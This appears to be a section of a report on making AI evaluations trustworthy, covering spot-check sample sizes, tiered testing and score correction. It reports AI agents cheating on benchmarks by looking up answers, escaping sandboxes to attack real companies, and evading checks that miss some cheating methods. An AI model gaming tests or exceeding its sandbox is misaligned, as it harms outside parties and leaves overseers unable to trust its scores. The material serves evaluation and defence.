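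*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) uses a similar model, in which people can either earn a credential or fake it. Their choice depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so a tester could check a tenth as many people and make the penalty ten times as large without changing people's choices. But the paper shows that combinations with the same product aren't equally good for society. False accusations are one reason to prefer more checks and smaller penalties. With fewer checks, fewer honest people are falsely accused, but each of them loses ten times as much.

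Testers can also improve the checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who can inspect eight of a company's 20 controls, with an 80% chance of noticing a fault in each. The chance of catching a particular fault is 8/20 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit and 69% over three. The book recommends better detection or better-chosen checks over more auditors. That makes sense where software can do the work cheaply. But perfect detection would raise the single-audit chance from 32% to only 40%, while inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 80%.

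A larger penalty may also achieve less than the formula suggests. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models a game between an AI system and an auditor who decides how often to check. When the penalty rises, the auditor checks less often, and in equilibrium the system misbehaves as often as before. Economists call this the paradox of penalties and dispute how well it holds in repeated games or games with more players. A tester can avoid the problem by committing in advance to a fixed rate of checks.

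Spot checks can deter an AI developer, which could lose customers or a contract if a tester withdrew its score. The model being tested has no job or money to lose. In an old prompt for a security test, CAISI warned agents that they would "fail the interview" if they looked up public exploits, though the interview was fictional. Its new prompt says an attempt will count as a failure unless the agent exploits the specified flaw. A failed attempt lowers the score, which matters to the developer.

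Training could give a model something closer to a penalty by reducing its reward whenever a check finds cheating. But if the checks miss some methods of cheating, training may teach the model to use those instead. Without such training, checking a sample of the model's runs mainly detects cheating and does little to deter it.

### How many cases must a tester check?

Suppose that a fault occurs independently in a share p of cases, and that the tester judges every examined case correctly. The number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is:

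n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| How often the fault occurs | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| 9 in 43 (21%) | 13 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 6 in 141,006 (0.004%) | about 70,000 |

The first rate is from AISI's tests of Mythos 5 in July 2026, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) re-examines. At that rate, even a small sample would probably have included a run in which the model acted against outsiders. The last rate is from Anthropic's first review of its own cybersecurity tests. Sampling works well for problems as common as the first, but it is hopeless for problems as rare as the last, where the tester might as well check every run.

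A sample that catches one incident can still miss others that differ from it. Anthropic found that four of its six runs had attacked the same company, while the other two runs were each a separate incident. If it had checked a random half of the runs, it would have had only a 25% chance of including both of those two.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer notices only 80% of faults, finding a problem that occurs in 1% of cases requires checking 373 cases instead of 299. False alarms become a burden when real problems are rare. A reviewer who wrongly flagged one run in 1,000 would have produced about 141 false alarms among Anthropic's runs, alongside six real cases.

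A sample can't reveal anything in records that the tester has left off the list being sampled. In its first review, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access. The agent missed some that did, including the run behind the fourth incident. Even checking every run on the original list would not have found that incident.

Where records exist, a tester can have software screen them all and people examine only the suspicious ones. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating, and recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much. Anthropic's later, much larger search also had two stages. It found the same four incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, although Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like.

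Testers who have to sample should concentrate on the riskiest runs. If all the incidents came from a known tenth of the runs, about 7,000 checks would be enough instead of 70,000. But testers can be wrong about which runs are risky. Anthropic believed that the sandboxes in its incidents had no internet access, so a tester who shared that belief might have skipped the runs where the incidents happened.

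### A tiered scheme for AI models

Testers of AI models could combine cheap and expensive checks in three tiers:

1. **Open tests for routine tracking.** Anyone can run public benchmarks on every new model, as long as readers treat the scores as provisional.
2. **Offline reruns of a sample.** A tester picks tasks at random after the developer has published its scores, and repeats them without internet access. If a tenth of the model's successes depended on looking up the answer, 29 of those successes would probably include at least one.
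3. **Full control for release decisions.** The tester uses secret or fresh questions in a sealed sandbox and screens every transcript.

The second tier can deter developers as well as catch mistakes, as long as they can't predict which tasks the tester will rerun and would lose something if the scores did not hold up.

Testers should be careful about copying the hiring rule that only high scorers need a retest. It works in hiring because applicants who cheat are trying to score high, but in a test of dangerous abilities, a low score allows a release, so testers should pay most attention to models that score just below the danger threshold. Rerunning the test offline would usually just lower the score further. The tester should instead try to improve the model's performance, for example by giving it more time or better tools inside the sandbox.

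Even if testers verify only a tenth of the scores, every run needs a secure sandbox when the agent can do serious harm. An agent that escapes during a routine, unchecked run can still attack a real company.

### Correcting an open score

Rerunning a sample of evaluations under controlled conditions can show roughly how much open scores are inflated. Fask, Englander and Wang did this with students, defining cheating as any statistically significant amount by which online scores exceeded classroom scores on equivalent tests.

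For an AI model, the tester should use the same tasks, time limit and number of attempts, and change only the setting. Suppose that a model solves 82% of 500 tasks with internet access. The tester picks 100 of them at random, of which the model had solved 80, and reruns them offline. It now solves 70. The estimated inflation is 10 points, and the corrected score for the whole test is:

82 − (80 − 70) = 72%

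Suppose that the model solved 14 of the sampled tasks only online and four only offline, as can happen when its answers vary between runs. The 95% margin on the gap, in percentage points, is then about:

1.96 × √(14 + 4 − 10²/100) ≈ 8

The real inflation could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points. This is enough to show that the open score is too high, but not to distinguish two models that are five points apart.

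The correction fails if the controlled setting changes anything besides cheating. The gap between the two scores will then also include the effect of losing legitimate documentation, or of an unfamiliar room on a student. Fask and colleagues' definition would count all of this as cheating. The opposite error occurs when a model has memorised the answers, because it scores just as well offline and the gap is close to zero even though both scores are inflated. To detect memorisation, the tester has to compare scores on old questions with scores on new ones of the same difficulty.

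An average correction can also be badly wrong for individuals. In the Spanish data, the average ability estimate of the 822 unflagged candidates fell from 1.21 at home to 1.16 under supervision. That of the 132 flagged candidates fell from 1.81 to 0.32 after the longer retest. The average fall was:

(822 × 0.05 + 132 × 1.49) / 954 ≈ 0.25

Subtracting 0.25 from every home score would leave the flagged candidates at 1.56, still well ahead of the unflagged at 0.96, but under supervision the flagged candidates scored far below the unflagged. The same problem arises with AI models, because some depend on looking up answers much more than others, as Cursor's audit found. A tester who wants to rank models therefore needs a separate sample of reruns for each.

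### The fallbacks compared

The table compares the main ways of making an evaluation more trustworthy, for people and for AI models.

| Fallback | What it stops | What it misses | Scale | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test centre | Most outside help and stand-ins | Leaked questions, hidden cameras, bribed staff | Large, but limited by seats | Travel and unfamiliar conditions |
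| Remote proctoring | Casual cheating | Help outside the camera's view | Very large | Undetected help and false flags |
| Home test with verification test | Large gains from cheating among those who advance | Small gains from cheating | Large | Honest scores that fall by chance |
| Offline sandbox | Looking up answers online | Memorised answers and scoring tricks | Large, mostly automatic | Missing tools and documentation |
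| Sandbox with an allowlist | Most web searches | Answers on approved sites | Large, mostly automatic | Useful sites missing from the list |
| Offline reruns of a sample | Common lookups that inflate a score | Rare events and memorised answers | Large, at a fraction of the cost | Wide margins of error |
| Held-out test | Training on the questions | Leaks through logs and repeated scoring | Usually hundreds of questions | Faults that outsiders can't see |
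| Fresh test | Memorised answers | Scoring tricks, and leaks once it is public | Small, with constant rewriting | Editions that differ in difficulty |
| Secure enclave | The developer reading the questions | Earlier leaks, or the release of a different model | Small so far | Questions that don't match real use |
| Supervised red-teaming | Secret AI use and false identities | Flaws that take longer than the session to find | Usually dozens of testers | Too little time |
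| Replayed conversations | Most test recognition | Rare disasters and new kinds of use | Over a million conversations | Changes in what users do |

Testers can combine several of these, for example by using fresh questions in an offline sandbox and reading a sample of the transcripts.
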